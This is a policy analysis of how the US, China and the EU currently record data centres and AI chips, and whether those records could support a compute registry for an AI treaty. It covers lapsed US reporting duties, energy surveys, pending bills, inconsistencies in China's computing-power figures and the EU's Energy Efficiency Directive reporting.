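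The proposed rule also included no way to check companies' answers. BIS could send back an incomplete answer, but the text didn't provide for visits or for comparisons with sales records. The Act allows inspections, so BIS could have added them. Finding owners that never filed would have been harder, because the process started with an email from the company.

Still, the rule would have been a useful start, because it would have given one office the legal power to demand answers, a fixed reporting schedule and regular contact with the companies that own the most hardware. The government would also have learned about large clusters before they existed, which is impossible through inspections. BIS could have added the missing questions without changing the regulation, and the order directed the Commerce Secretary to keep the thresholds up to date. In a few years this might have grown into a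 registry, although a much lower threshold would have brought in many smaller owners, for whom 333 hours a year would be a real burden.

### The revocation of January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through *Executive Order 14148* (White House, 2025). That order broadly repealed Biden-era policies, and its opening section did not single out cluster reporting. Trump confirmed the revocation to Congress that March in *House Document 119-28* (White House, 2025).

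The instruction to collect cluster reports lapsed that day, along with the interim definition of a cluster. Regular reporting had not yet begun. In almost 15 months, the duty had led to one survey of model developers and one proposed rule.

The proposed rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in a database of AI policies, still listed it as unfinished in November 2024. BIS does not appear to have issued a final version, and it is unclear whether it formally withdrew the proposal. The proposal had cited the revoked order and the Defense Production Act as legal authority. A president cannot repeal the Act, so BIS could probably have run another survey under section 705 if the new administration had wanted one.

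BIS doesn't seem to have said publicly whether it kept, used or destroyed the answers from the 2024 survey. Even if it kept them, they would be of little use for a declaration now, because they describe the holdings of a few companies before most of today's large clusters existed.

Bullock had written in October 2024 that the reporting requirements would last unless the next administration scrapped them. A final rule would have been somewhat safer, because an agency normally has to give notice and take comments before it repeals one. But BIS took more than ten months to publish its proposal, and the revocation came only 101 days after comments closed. The Center for AI Policy had urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly, and Bullock too would have preferred a law. Congress could also repeal a law, but a new president could not do so alone.

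If a president revoked the order behind the US registry, a treaty would still bind the United States, but the government would have no new reports on which to base its next declaration. Other countries would have good reason to ask about this before they accepted an American declaration.

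## What US agencies can count now

The duty to report clusters lapsed in January 2025, and no other federal rule seems to have replaced it. Federal agencies have since taken a much closer interest in data centres, mainly because of the electricity they use. According to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026), the Energy Department estimated that data centres used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and expected them to use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. Within a year or two the government could probably assemble a decent list of large data centres and their power capacity, but it has no comparable source for the chips inside them.

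### The pilot surveys of 2026

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, launched three voluntary pilot studies of data centre energy use in March 2026. It used web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state, and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies that operated data centres in these regions and planned to ask each about at least one site. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, cooling and "server metrics".

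The last of these covers metrics that Particle.news' *EIA Plans Mandatory Nationwide Survey of Data Center Energy Use* describes as measures of efficiency. A company can report how efficiently its servers run without revealing whether they contain H100s or ordinary processors.

The answers would make a poor inventory in any case, because companies could decline to take part and those that agreed could choose which site to describe. A company with a dozen data centres in Northern Virginia might report only one. The list of 196 companies may prove more useful than their answers, because any later survey has to start with a list of whom to ask, and the rule BIS proposed in 2024 did not have one.

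### Form EIA-872

On 27 November 2026 EIA proposed a national survey, Form EIA-872, for every data centre designed to supply at least 1 MW to its computing equipment. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), EIA expects 1,400 respondents to file once a year and to spend 12,200 hours in total, or just under nine hours each. EIA plans to run the survey in 2027, covering 2026, and is taking comments until 26 January 2027.

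One megawatt can power about 780 H100s, so the survey would cover far smaller sites than the 2023 duty did. The threshold applies to design capacity, so an owner could not avoid the survey by running chips slowly. A server room with 500 H100s would need about 0.64 MW, so it would still be exempt.

EIA's definition of a data centre covers both separate buildings and marked-off areas within buildings, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). Several buildings that share power and cooling count as a campus, which also has to report. Dividing a cluster among neighbouring buildings would therefore do little to help an owner avoid reporting unless each building had its own power and cooling.

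EIA didn't specify in the November notice whether companies would have to answer the national survey, according to Voltgrid News. It had earlier said that the survey would be mandatory and in place by 30 September 2026, a date it missed. EIA probably still intends to make it mandatory, since a voluntary survey would be an odd way to replace estimates with a full count. The final form should make this clear.

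The notice doesn't list the questions either. It says they concern energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics", which could include the type of server but doesn't obviously include the model of chip. EIA could add two questions, on the models and numbers of AI chips, with little extra work for companies that own their servers. BIS had expected its own reports to take each company about 333 hours a year, nearly 40 times as long as Form EIA-872, although those reports also covered AI models. The questions would work less well in colocation buildings, where tenants own the servers.

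Even if the survey asked about chips, the government might not be able to use the answers in a declaration, because EIA plans to collect them under a 2018 confidentiality law that restricts data collected for statistics to statistical uses, and to publish only totals. Inspectors would also face a delay, since a cluster that opens in January 2027 would first appear in the 2028 survey.

### Large electricity users and the new energy law

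Electricity companies have to plan for large customers before connecting them, so their records include unfinished sites. 商傳媒 reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity markets, has approved a requirement that utilities in PJM's territory list customers of 50 MW or more in a large-load register. PJM operates the grid in much of the eastern United States, including Northern Virginia.

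A 50 MW site could hold about 39,000 H100s or 20,000 Rubins. The Rubins would total 8 × 10^19 OP/s at FP16, slightly below the Biden administration's 2023 threshold, or 3.5 × 10^20 at FP8, well above it. The register should therefore include most new sites near that threshold. It would also include steelworks and other factories. NERC, which writes reliability rules for the grid, has proposed standards specifically for data centres of at least 50 MW on lines of 100 kV or more. If FERC approves them, a list of the sites they cover would leave out the factories.

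*DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the Energy Department, in an October filing to FERC, argued for the ability to track continuously whether a planned project starts up, shrinks, is delayed or falls through. The department wanted to charge the right customers for new power plants. With the same tracking, a national authority would know when to expect chips at a new site.

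A register of grid customers can miss data centres that generate their own power. A site with 60 MW of gas turbines and a 20 MW grid connection might never reach the threshold. Owners could also stay below it by dividing a campus among several customer accounts, unless the rules combined them.

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act will add figures from utilities across the country. President Trump signed it on 3 December 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). Most of the act, which EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026) lists as H.R. 2347, concerns permits for energy projects and power lines. But it also requires EIA to change Form EIA-861, the annual report of utilities' electricity sales, to cover computing loads (as 商傳媒 reported). Utilities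 would have to report their sales to data centres separately, according to a fact sheet that Edwards cites from Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors.

EIA's data on electricity sales to data centres will improve national statistics more than it helps a registry. A utility that reports selling 876,000 MWh to data centres in a year has supplied an average of 100 MW, which could power one huge AI site or a hundred small data centres that host websites. If EIA asked utilities to list each site, the form would be a good way to find data centres missing from other records. Utilities still couldn't report which chips a site uses, because an electricity meter doesn't show what equipment is drawing the power.

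### Export-control files

Each application to BIS for a licence to export advanced AI chips lists the chip model, quantity, buyer and intended use. The exporter also has to investigate the customer. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes checks on the buyer's business history, source of funds and ultimate owners. BIS can later check that the chips went where the licence allowed.

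All this applies only to exports. A company in Ohio that buys 50,000 chips for a data centre in Ohio needs no export licence, so BIS gets no application. But a chip shipped from a factory in Taiwan to the United Arab Emirates can need an American licence without ever entering the United States. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to two companies in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. The department probably knows more about those purchases than about most domestic purchases of the same size.

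The contrast would have been greater under a rule that BIS drafted and withdrew in March 2026. According to Fudan University's account of the leaked draft, a foreign company that wanted more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would probably have had to describe its data centre's purpose, the customers renting its computing power and the design of its models. An American company buying the same chips for use in the United States would not have had to file anything.

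The government also can't calculate the domestic stock by subtracting licensed exports from production, because exports to many allied countries don't need a licence and makers don't appear to have any general duty to report how many chips they produce. One recent policy might fill a small part of this gap. Since January 2026 BIS has considered exports of some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case, with conditions that include a 50% cap on sales. If BIS measures that cap against a maker's American sales, it will need to have a national sales total for a few chip models, though not the buyers' addresses.

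### The bills of 2026

Several bills in Congress would expand these records, but none has become law, and all will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them. Democrats wrote all the data-centre bills discussed below and will control the House from January, so those bills will have a better chance there than they had in 2026.

Two of the proposals deal with AI developers and their models. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has since changed, would regulate developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Many of its duties would apply only to developers that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A register of these developers and their owners would help the government identify some of the biggest users of chips. But it would omit a cloud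 company that owned 100,000 chips and trained no models of its own, and it wouldn't show where any developer's chips were. The July text would also let officials raise the training threshold but not lower it. Officials running a compute registry would need to be able to lower its threshold, so that it could cover smaller clusters as software improved.

Senator Mark Warner's package of July 2026 includes a public registry of frontier models. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, explains that the bill (S.5061) would also give the National Security Agency access to each model at least 21 days before release. The bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, so a developer could have to register one that it trained on a fairly small cluster. The entries would therefore be of little help in counting hardware, though this definition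 might be a sensible way to regulate models.

Warner's other bill on AI infrastructure, S.5054, covers data centres with a power demand of 25 MW or more, enough for about 19,600 H100s. Operators would report their electricity use, water use and backup power every year, and new sites would file estimates 180 days before opening. The Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would publish the reports. Operators that knowingly failed to report could have to pay up to $100,000 a day, although the draft doesn't specify which agency would collect the money.

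S.5054 would also cancel any confidentiality clause that stopped a company from making the required disclosures. A registry law would need a similar provision, since a building operator may have promised its tenants secrecy. The bill mentions graphics processors, the type of chip that includes the H100, but only in its tax rules. A site with at least one graphics processor and at least 20% of its facilities devoted to AI would have to meet a green-building standard to keep a tax break. The bill doesn't explain how to calculate the 20%, and its reporting rules don't cover chips.

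Representative Eugene Vindman's Data Center Oversight Act, introduced in late October 2026, comes closest to a registry of buildings. Under the bill, EIA would collect and publish information on existing and planned data centres, including their owners and their energy and water use (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). Companies that failed to report, or gave misleading answers, could pay up to $1 million a day. Because EIA would publish the information, a national authority could use it without the confidentiality problem of Form EIA-872. Congress would mainly need to add the number and model of chips, and require tenants to report the chips they own.

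H.R. 9183, a bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán, would require operators of AI facilities above 50 MW, including connected groups of buildings, to report their environmental effects to the EPA each year. The bill sets no dollar amount for penalties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The EPA would first ask for corrective action and could fine an operator only if the report was still missing six months after it was due. Because the bill covers only AI facilities, the reports would give the government a list of large sites that house AI chips, which it now lacks. However, operators of sites that combine AI with other computing could argue that they were exempt.

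An amendment drafted by U.S. Senator Dick Durbin would instead have operators report to their state government, and to federal agencies only if the state had no programme of its own. States could choose the form of the reports, so a national authority might have to reconcile dozens of formats before adding up the figures.

### Fields in each federal source

Even complete energy records would leave a wide range of possible computing speeds. A site with 100 MW of power could hold about 78,000 H100s, totaling 7.8 × 10^19 OP/s at FP16. It could also hold 40,000 Rubins, totaling 1.6 × 10^20 OP/s, or ordinary servers with no AI chips. To narrow the range, the government would have to ask the owners, and BIS could probably still do so through a one-off survey under the Defense Production Act.

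The table shows which fields each existing source supplies and each proposed source would supply. "Not listed" means the published descriptions don't mention the field.

| Source and status in December 2026 | Location | Owner | Power | Chip type | Computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA pilots (voluntary, three regions) | Chosen sites only | Operator | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Form EIA-872 (proposed) | Probably | Probably the operator | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
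| Form EIA-861 (law signed, form not yet changed) | Utility's area, perhaps sites | Not listed | Electricity sold | No | No |
| PJM large-load register (approved) | Probably | Electricity customer | Yes, from 50 MW | No | No |
| Export-control files (in use) | Foreign buyers only | Foreign buyers only | No | Yes, for licensed exports | Can be calculated for licensed exports |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (bill) | No | Developers, if registered | No | No | No; counts training operations |
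| Warner's model registry, S.5061 (bill) | No | Model provider | No | No | No |
| Warner's data-centre bill, S.5054 | Probably | Not listed | Yes, from 25 MW | No | No |
| Vindman's Data Center Oversight Act (bill) | Probably | Yes | Energy use | Not listed | Not listed |
| Beyer and Barragán's H.R. 9183 (bill) | Probably | Probably the operator | Shows that the site exceeds 50 MW | Not listed | Not listed |

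## China's national computing-power statistics

Unlike the United States, China publishes a national total for AI computing power. The latest figure is 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026). One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second, so at FP16 the total equals about 2.6 million H100s. Chinese officials compile the figure to plan investment, not for a treaty, but the records behind it are probably closer to a compute registry than anything the US government has.

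### The agencies that count

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates industry and telecoms, regularly announces China's "intelligent" computing power, the kind suited to AI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the ministry, develops methods for measuring computing power and ranks the provinces. The National Data Administration, a separate agency, publishes its own totals.

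MIIT and the National Data Administration give different totals for national computing power. On 20 July 2026 MIIT announced 2,185 EFLOPS for the end of June, as CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026) reported. Eight days later the National Data Administration gave 2,400 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *Big data expo in China to showcase latest computing power, AI innovations* (2026). A report released at a data expo in August put the country's eight main computing regions at 2,140 EFLOPS at the end of June, or nearly 90% of the national total (Xinhua's *Стремительный рост спроса на искусственный интеллект ускоряет развертывание сети вычислительных мощностей* (2026)). That also implies a total of about 2,400 EFLOPS at the end of June, so growth in July cannot account for all of the difference. The difference is roughly 200 EFLOPS, equivalent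 to 200,000 H100s, and neither agency seems to have explained it.

Provinces also publish their own computing-power figures. Jiangsu had 284 data centres at the end of 2025, with 65.5 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power, according to the Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). Jiangsu came second in a national index of computing power, yet its figure is only 4% of the national total for that date. The index may cover much more than AI chips, and Jiangsu may have measured speed at a different precision. Whatever the reason, outsiders can't expect the provinces' published figures to add up to the national total.

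The original records belong to the companies that own the chips or run the buildings, including cloud firms, data-centre firms and telecom operators such as China Mobile.

### From server sales to a national total

CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* estimated the world's stock of AI computing power by multiplying the number of AI servers shipped each year by their average speed that year, then adding up the latest six years. It seems to have used the same method for China. It counted 19.6 million general servers and 500,000 AI servers shipped there over six years, and put their combined speed at 202 EFLOPS in 2021. Some of the data came from market-research firms such as IDC and Gartner.

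This method assumes that every server runs for six years in the country where the maker sold it. If a company scraps a server after three years, it stays in the total for another three. A smuggled server never enters the total. The method also doesn't record locations, so it could not produce a list of sites.

The same white paper gives a lower figure, 140 EFLOPS, for computing "infrastructure", which means data centres. It breaks this figure down by province, which suggests the data came from provinces or operators rather than sales. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) similarly defines computing power as what the servers in data centres can do, and adds together general, intelligent and supercomputing power.

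The two methods give very different totals. CAICT estimated from sales that China had 45% of the world's 232 EFLOPS of intelligent computing in 2021, or about 104 EFLOPS. MIIT reported only 90 EFLOPS for the end of 2024. China's stock of AI chips surely did not shrink in those three years, so MIIT was presumably counting a narrower set of machines.

### The jump from 90 to 788 EFLOPS

The table gives the main published figures, with H100-equivalents calculated at 990 TFLOP/s.

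| Date | Published by | EFLOPS | Precision | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | MIIT | 90 | Probably FP32 | Not comparable |
| June 2025 | MIIT | 788 | FP16 (inferred) | 0.80 million |
| End of 2025 | National Data Administration | 1,590 | FP16 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | MIIT | 1,882 | Probably FP16 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | MIIT | 2,185 | FP16 | 2.21 million |
| July 2026 | National Data Administration | 2,450 | FP16 | 2.47 million |
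| September 2026 | A state research institute | 2,592 | Probably FP16 | 2.62 million |
| 2030 (target) | MIIT | 9,800 | Probably FP16 | 9.90 million |

The first two rows imply almost ninefold growth in six months. China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) gave the ministry's figure of 90 EFLOPS, and Gu (2025), in *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*, gave 788. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) reported a vice-minister's announcement of the second figure that August, but did not state the numerical precision or mention a new unit.

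MIIT almost certainly switched from reporting capacity in FP32 to reporting it in FP16. CAICT's white paper had converted all its figures to FP32, and the 2023 action plan appears to continue that series. The plan's target for 2025 was 300 EFLOPS in total, with 35% of it (105 EFLOPS) for intelligent computing. The 90 EFLOPS reported for the end of 2024 is on course for the 105 EFLOPS target, but 788 EFLOPS is far above it.

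Economic Information Daily's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026) labels the June 2026 total of 2,185 EFLOPS as FP16 and gives its annual growth as 177%. Dividing 2,185 by 2.77 gives 789 EFLOPS for June 2025, so the figure reported for that month must also be in FP16.

Other estimates also suggest that the stock did not really grow ninefold. IDC and the server maker Inspur put China's intelligent computing power at 725 EFLOPS in 2024, as Gu had reported that February, and expected 43% growth in 2025. *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025), an August news report, gave a similar forecast. MIIT's figure for March 2025 was 748 EFLOPS, so nearly all of the jump occurred in a single quarter.

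A change of unit could plausibly explain a jump of this size. Nvidia rates the H100 at 67 TFLOP/s in ordinary FP32 arithmetic and 990 in dense FP16, a ratio of nearly 15. The ratio for its older V100 is about 8. The reported total for a stock with many older chips could therefore have risen from 90 to about 750 EFLOPS without anyone installing a new chip. Calculating the exact conversion would require knowing which chips were in the stock.

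### The doubling that followed

The growth since mid-2025 is harder to explain, because the unit seems to have stayed the same. MIIT's figures rose by 40 EFLOPS between March and June 2025. Xinhua reported that the September 2026 total was up 146% on the year, which implies about 1,050 EFLOPS in September 2025. By March 2026 the ministry's total was 1,882 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The total therefore grew by an average of more than 400 EFLOPS a quarter between September 2025 and March 2026, ten times the increase between March and June 2025.

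Some of China's biggest buyers were short of chips for much of this time. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, and missed the company's target. Its president blamed the supply of graphics processors, saying Tencent had long been unable to buy the cards it wanted (Yang (2026), in *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂 关键是要把算力资源用好*).

Both accounts can be true. Other buyers may have installed large numbers of Chinese-made chips that Tencent couldn't get or didn't want. Officials may also have discovered existing data centres as they improved their monitoring, which would have made the total rise faster than the stock of chips. No published document seems to separate new chips from newly counted ones. A registry would do so, because each entry would have an installation date.

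The ministry's count of large AI computing facilities may be out of date. MIIT counted 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each at the end of June 2026, and Xinhua gave the same number for the end of September. In those three months, national computing power grew by 407 EFLOPS, equivalent to about 410,000 H100s. All of that growth could have gone into smaller sites and existing large ones, but it seems more likely that nobody had updated the count.

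### Comparison with Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the number of AI chips from sales and other public evidence. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China. China's official total for June 2026 is equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate.

Much of that gap may come from comparing different dates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch's data with the year 2025, so the official figure for the end of 2025 is a fairer match. That figure is equivalent to 1.6 million H100s, so the gap shrinks from about 1.1 million to about 0.5 million.

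The size of the gap also depends on the unit. Koopmanschap and Barten write of "chips", but Epoch may have counted H100-equivalents. If the 1.12 million are physical chips, they would need to average about 1,420 TFLOP/s at FP16 to produce the official total. That is over 40% faster than an H100, and Nvidia's H800 and H20 are no faster than an H100 at this precision, so the real gap would be larger than it looks.

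Epoch also attributes 3.36 million chips to smaller companies and unknown owners. If about one in seven of those chips were in China, the gap of 0.5 million would disappear.

The Chinese total may also include chips too old or too slow for Epoch to count. If half of the 500,000 AI servers in CAICT's 2021 estimate were still running, each with four chips as fast as the V100 (125 TFLOP/s at FP16), they would add 125 EFLOPS, about a quarter of the gap. Epoch may have missed some Chinese-made chips too, because these are probably harder for outsiders to count than Nvidia's.

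If some data centres reported the doubled speeds that include sparsity, they would have to make up about 60% of the official total to explain the whole gap.

Unfinished sites could also inflate the total. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that China Mobile has contracts for more than 7 GW of AI data centres. That much power could support servers with about 5.5 million H100 chips, twice the national total, so the total can't include all of it. The National Data Administration describes the capacity in its main computing regions as already built. But a province that counted a building as finished before its chips arrived could add a lot to the total.

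This comparison is weak evidence of deliberate overstatement, though it doesn't rule it out. The differences in dates, owners and types of chip could explain the whole gap at the end of 2025. To check this, an outsider would need to know how many chips of each model China has, which neither agency appears to publish.

### The eight hubs and the monitoring platforms

China's government has encouraged companies to build data centres in eight national hubs. Four are in regions with heavy demand: the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and the Chengdu-Chongqing area in the south-west. The other four are Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, where land and electricity are cheaper. The hubs hold more than 80% of the country's intelligent computing power. This concentration would help inspectors plan their visits, but each hub is a region rather than a single site, and Inner Mongolia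 alone is larger than France and Germany combined.

In the 2023 action plan, MIIT and five other government bodies told officials to improve data collection and push large data centres to join a national platform. The ministry's plan for 2026 to 2030 sets the target of 9,800 EFLOPS and calls for some clusters with at least 100,000 AI chips, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). Reaching that target from the September 2026 total requires growth of only about 37% a year.

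China now has two national platforms. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that the National Data Administration's platform monitored 1,129 computing facilities at the end of 2025. Users elsewhere could send work through the platform to 110 EFLOPS of the capacity, about 7% of the national total. Gao's *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026) confirms that the agency measured the national total at FP16.

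By August 2026 the platform was monitoring 1,450 EFLOPS, and Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026) reported that more than 20 organisations that schedule computing work had joined it. Gao and Xiang's *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (2026) reported a national total of 2,450 EFLOPS at the end of July, so the platform covered 59% of it. People's Daily's *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026) put the share above 60% in September.

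The agency includes the other 1,000 EFLOPS, equivalent to about a million H100s, in its total but does not monitor it, so it must get that part from other reports or estimates. If China based a declaration only on the monitoring platform, it could omit nearly as many chips as Epoch attributes to the whole country.

MIIT's China Computing Power Platform nominally has wider coverage. In September the ministry announced that it had achieved unified nationwide monitoring, and a CAICT official said the platform now connected the systems of 31 provinces and the government could now establish how much computing power the country had (Zhou (2026), in *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测*). Zhou's report listed the problems that led to the platform, including scattered facilities, an unclear count of resources and late monitoring data.

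Connecting 31 provincial systems is easier than connecting every data centre, but if a province's system covers only 50 of its 80 AI sites, the national platform receives data on only those 50. MIIT doesn't seem to have published what share of facilities or chips its platform covers. The 31 provinces also exclude Hong Kong and Macau, which a Chinese declaration might have to include.

Companies can have commercial reasons to join. The Shanghai Data Bureau's *上海市数据局、上海市通信管理局关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026) invited companies to supply computing power through the city's platforms. Suppliers had to connect their systems and report the type and amount of their computing power, and in return could offer it to local users. This attracts companies with chips to rent out, but a company like Tencent, which needs more chips than it has, gains much less by joining.

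The national plan for linking computing centres, *算力互联互通行动计划*, has the same limit. It deals with "public" computing power, which companies make available to others, and aims to connect the public resources of leading companies by 2026 and most public computing power nationwide by 2028. A cluster that a developer kept for its own models could remain outside the system, although such clusters would matter most to a treaty on advanced AI.

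### Local targets and idle chips

Local governments have reasons to report high figures. CAICT ranks provinces by computing power, and Jiangsu's government publicised the province's high ranking. Zheng and Mou's *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”* describes how officials in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, want the city to become the "world's computing valley".

Chongqing aims to have 100 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power available for scheduling by 2027, according to the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026). That is almost as much as the National Data Administration's platform could schedule nationwide at the end of 2025. The city also plans to use data centres in Xinjiang, more than 2,000 km away. If Chongqing counted the chips there towards its target and Xinjiang counted them as local capacity, a national total would include them twice. Giving each site a facility number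 would prevent this.

The 2023 action plan called for closer review of new projects in areas where less than half of the rack space was in use. A local government that wanted another data centre would therefore have a reason to exaggerate how full its existing ones were.

MIIT reported that 71.4% of rack space nationwide was in use in June 2026. This is a poor measure of how much the chips are used, because a rack full of idle servers still counts as in use. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告(2025 年)* (2025) found that the use of AI computing centres varied widely, with particular room for improvement at those led by local governments or state investors.

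A declaration should include idle chips, because their owner could start using them for a prohibited training run at any time. But errors in counting them are harder to notice. Paying customers would soon complain if a data centre had only half the chips it advertised, whereas in a centre with few customers, missing or broken chips could stay in the official figures for years.

### Military systems, supercomputers and chips abroad

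China doesn't mention military computers in its published statistics. It may count them separately or leave them out altogether, but other governments can't tell which from the public total. This is a bigger problem for a treaty than an inflated provincial figure, because a missing military site could be a deliberate violation.

Supercomputers are a borderline case. Dongarra (2026) describes LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that uses only general-purpose processors (CPUs). MIIT classifies CPUs as general computing power, and graphics processors and similar chips as intelligent computing power. But each of LineShine's processors runs at up to 241 TFLOP/s at FP16, about a quarter of an H100's speed, so about 4,100 of them would supply one EFLOPS. Under a treaty that set its limits by computing speed, a machine like this might have to be declared even if it was not counted in the intelligent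 computing total.

China has also stopped submitting details of its fastest machines to the Top500, an international ranking of supercomputers, amid tensions with the United States, according to The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*. The figure of 6,000 comes from dividing China's total AI computing power by the speed of its listed supercomputers. The article explains that this ratio is misleading because the Top500 uses a more demanding kind of arithmetic and the AI total covers data centres across the country.

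Chinese companies' chips abroad are a separate gap. The 2023 action plan encouraged these companies to build computing facilities overseas, particularly in countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. If a treaty required each country to declare the chips on its territory, the host countries would be responsible for declaring these, and chips in a host country without a registry might go undeclared.

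### What a facility-level declaration would need

China could probably list its large AI data centres sooner than the United States. Officials already receive data, possibly more than once a year, from individual facilities in the part of the stock that the National Data Administration monitors. The identifiers that the interconnection plan assigns to computing resources could also serve as permanent facility numbers if each one referred to a physical site rather than a service for sale.

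The list would still need details that officials don't appear to collect everywhere, especially the model, quantity and serial numbers of the chips. MIIT and the National Data Administration would have to agree on which facilities to count and on what date. The government would also need to require companies that use all their chips themselves to report, and decide how to handle military sites and Hong Kong.

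Some owners would be more reluctant to report to a treaty body than to a local platform. A company that had obtained Nvidia chips in breach of US export controls would not want their serial numbers in a document that Americans could read. China's data and secrecy laws could also prevent some records from leaving the country.

A treaty would also weaken the incentive to exaggerate. A province that has 15,000 chips but claims 20,000 may gain a better ranking today. Under inspection, it would have to explain where the other 5,000 were, and foreign governments might suspect that it had moved them to a secret site. China would therefore need to audit its figures before filing its first declaration. As an early step, it could publish how many chips of each model were in the country on a single date, without addresses or owners. Other governments could compare those numbers with chipmakers' sales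 before anyone agreed to inspections.

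## Data-centre reporting in the European Union

Since 2024 the European Union has required data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to file a yearly report in a common database. The reports are compulsory and each one covers a single site, so the database is closer to a compute registry than China's published totals or the American pilot surveys. But the EU created it to measure energy and water use, and operators don't have to report their AI chips. Only 770 data centres filed in the first round, roughly a third of the estimated number in the EU.

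### The duty to report

The duty to report comes from Article 12 of the Energy Efficiency Directive, which the EU revised in 2023. Data centres that work only for defence or civil protection are exempt, so a declaration would need another source for military computers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details of reporting. The company that runs the data centre must report on the previous calendar year by 15 May each year, although the first deadline was 15 September 2024. It files through a national platform if its country has one, and otherwise enters the figures directly in the European database.

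The 500 kW threshold applies to the nominal power of all the servers, storage and network equipment installed in the data centre, including colocation tenants' equipment. That is enough power for about 390 H100s. Germany has lowered the threshold to 300 kW for its own data centres.

The rule for campuses is weaker. Each operator on a campus files for its own data centre, and the regulation doesn't add neighbouring data centres together. Three neighbouring 400 kW data centres with different operators would apparently all be exempt, although together they could hold more than 900 H100s.

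The Commission can see every report, which would help if the EU ever collected declarations for its members, as Euratom does for nuclear material. Each government can see the reports from its own territory. The public sees only totals and averages.

### What the form asks

The table compares the form with the fields that a compute registry needs.

| Registry field | What EU operators report |
|---|---|
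| Address | Name of the data centre and its municipality |
| Owners | Owner and operator of the data centre, with contact details, but not its tenants |
| Chip model, number and serial numbers | Nothing |
| Condition of the chips | Nothing |
| Computing speed | A server capacity score that covers AI chips poorly |
| Network | Bandwidth and traffic into and out of the computer room, but not between servers |
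| Power | Installed IT power, averaged over the year, and electricity used |
| Dates | Month of opening; servers and storage in place on 31 December |

The missing street address is a minor problem, because an official can ask the operator for it, but the lack of information about chips is a major one. The nearest substitute is the server capacity score, which adds up each server's result on SERT, a standard test of server performance. Operators can look up a server's result by its CPU's part number. Consultants who studied the first reports for the Commission warned that the score might not capture the performance of servers with graphics processors. A server with eight H100s could therefore score much the same as an ordinary server with the same CPUs.

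The score can also leave out older machines. Operators only have to include servers installed since the regulation took effect in June 2024, so a cluster of H100s from 2023 might not appear in it at all. (The form also asks for storage capacity in petabytes, which would be of little use in a declaration.)

Installed power is more useful, but reporting it as an average can badly understate a growing site's capacity. Suppose a data centre has 1 MW of equipment until the end of September 2026, then adds a 20 MW AI cluster, enough for about 15,700 H100s. If the operator weights the average by time, it will report 6 MW in May 2027. An inspector who relied on that figure would expect at most 4,700 H100s. A declaration needs the figure for a fixed date, which the form already requires for servers and storage.

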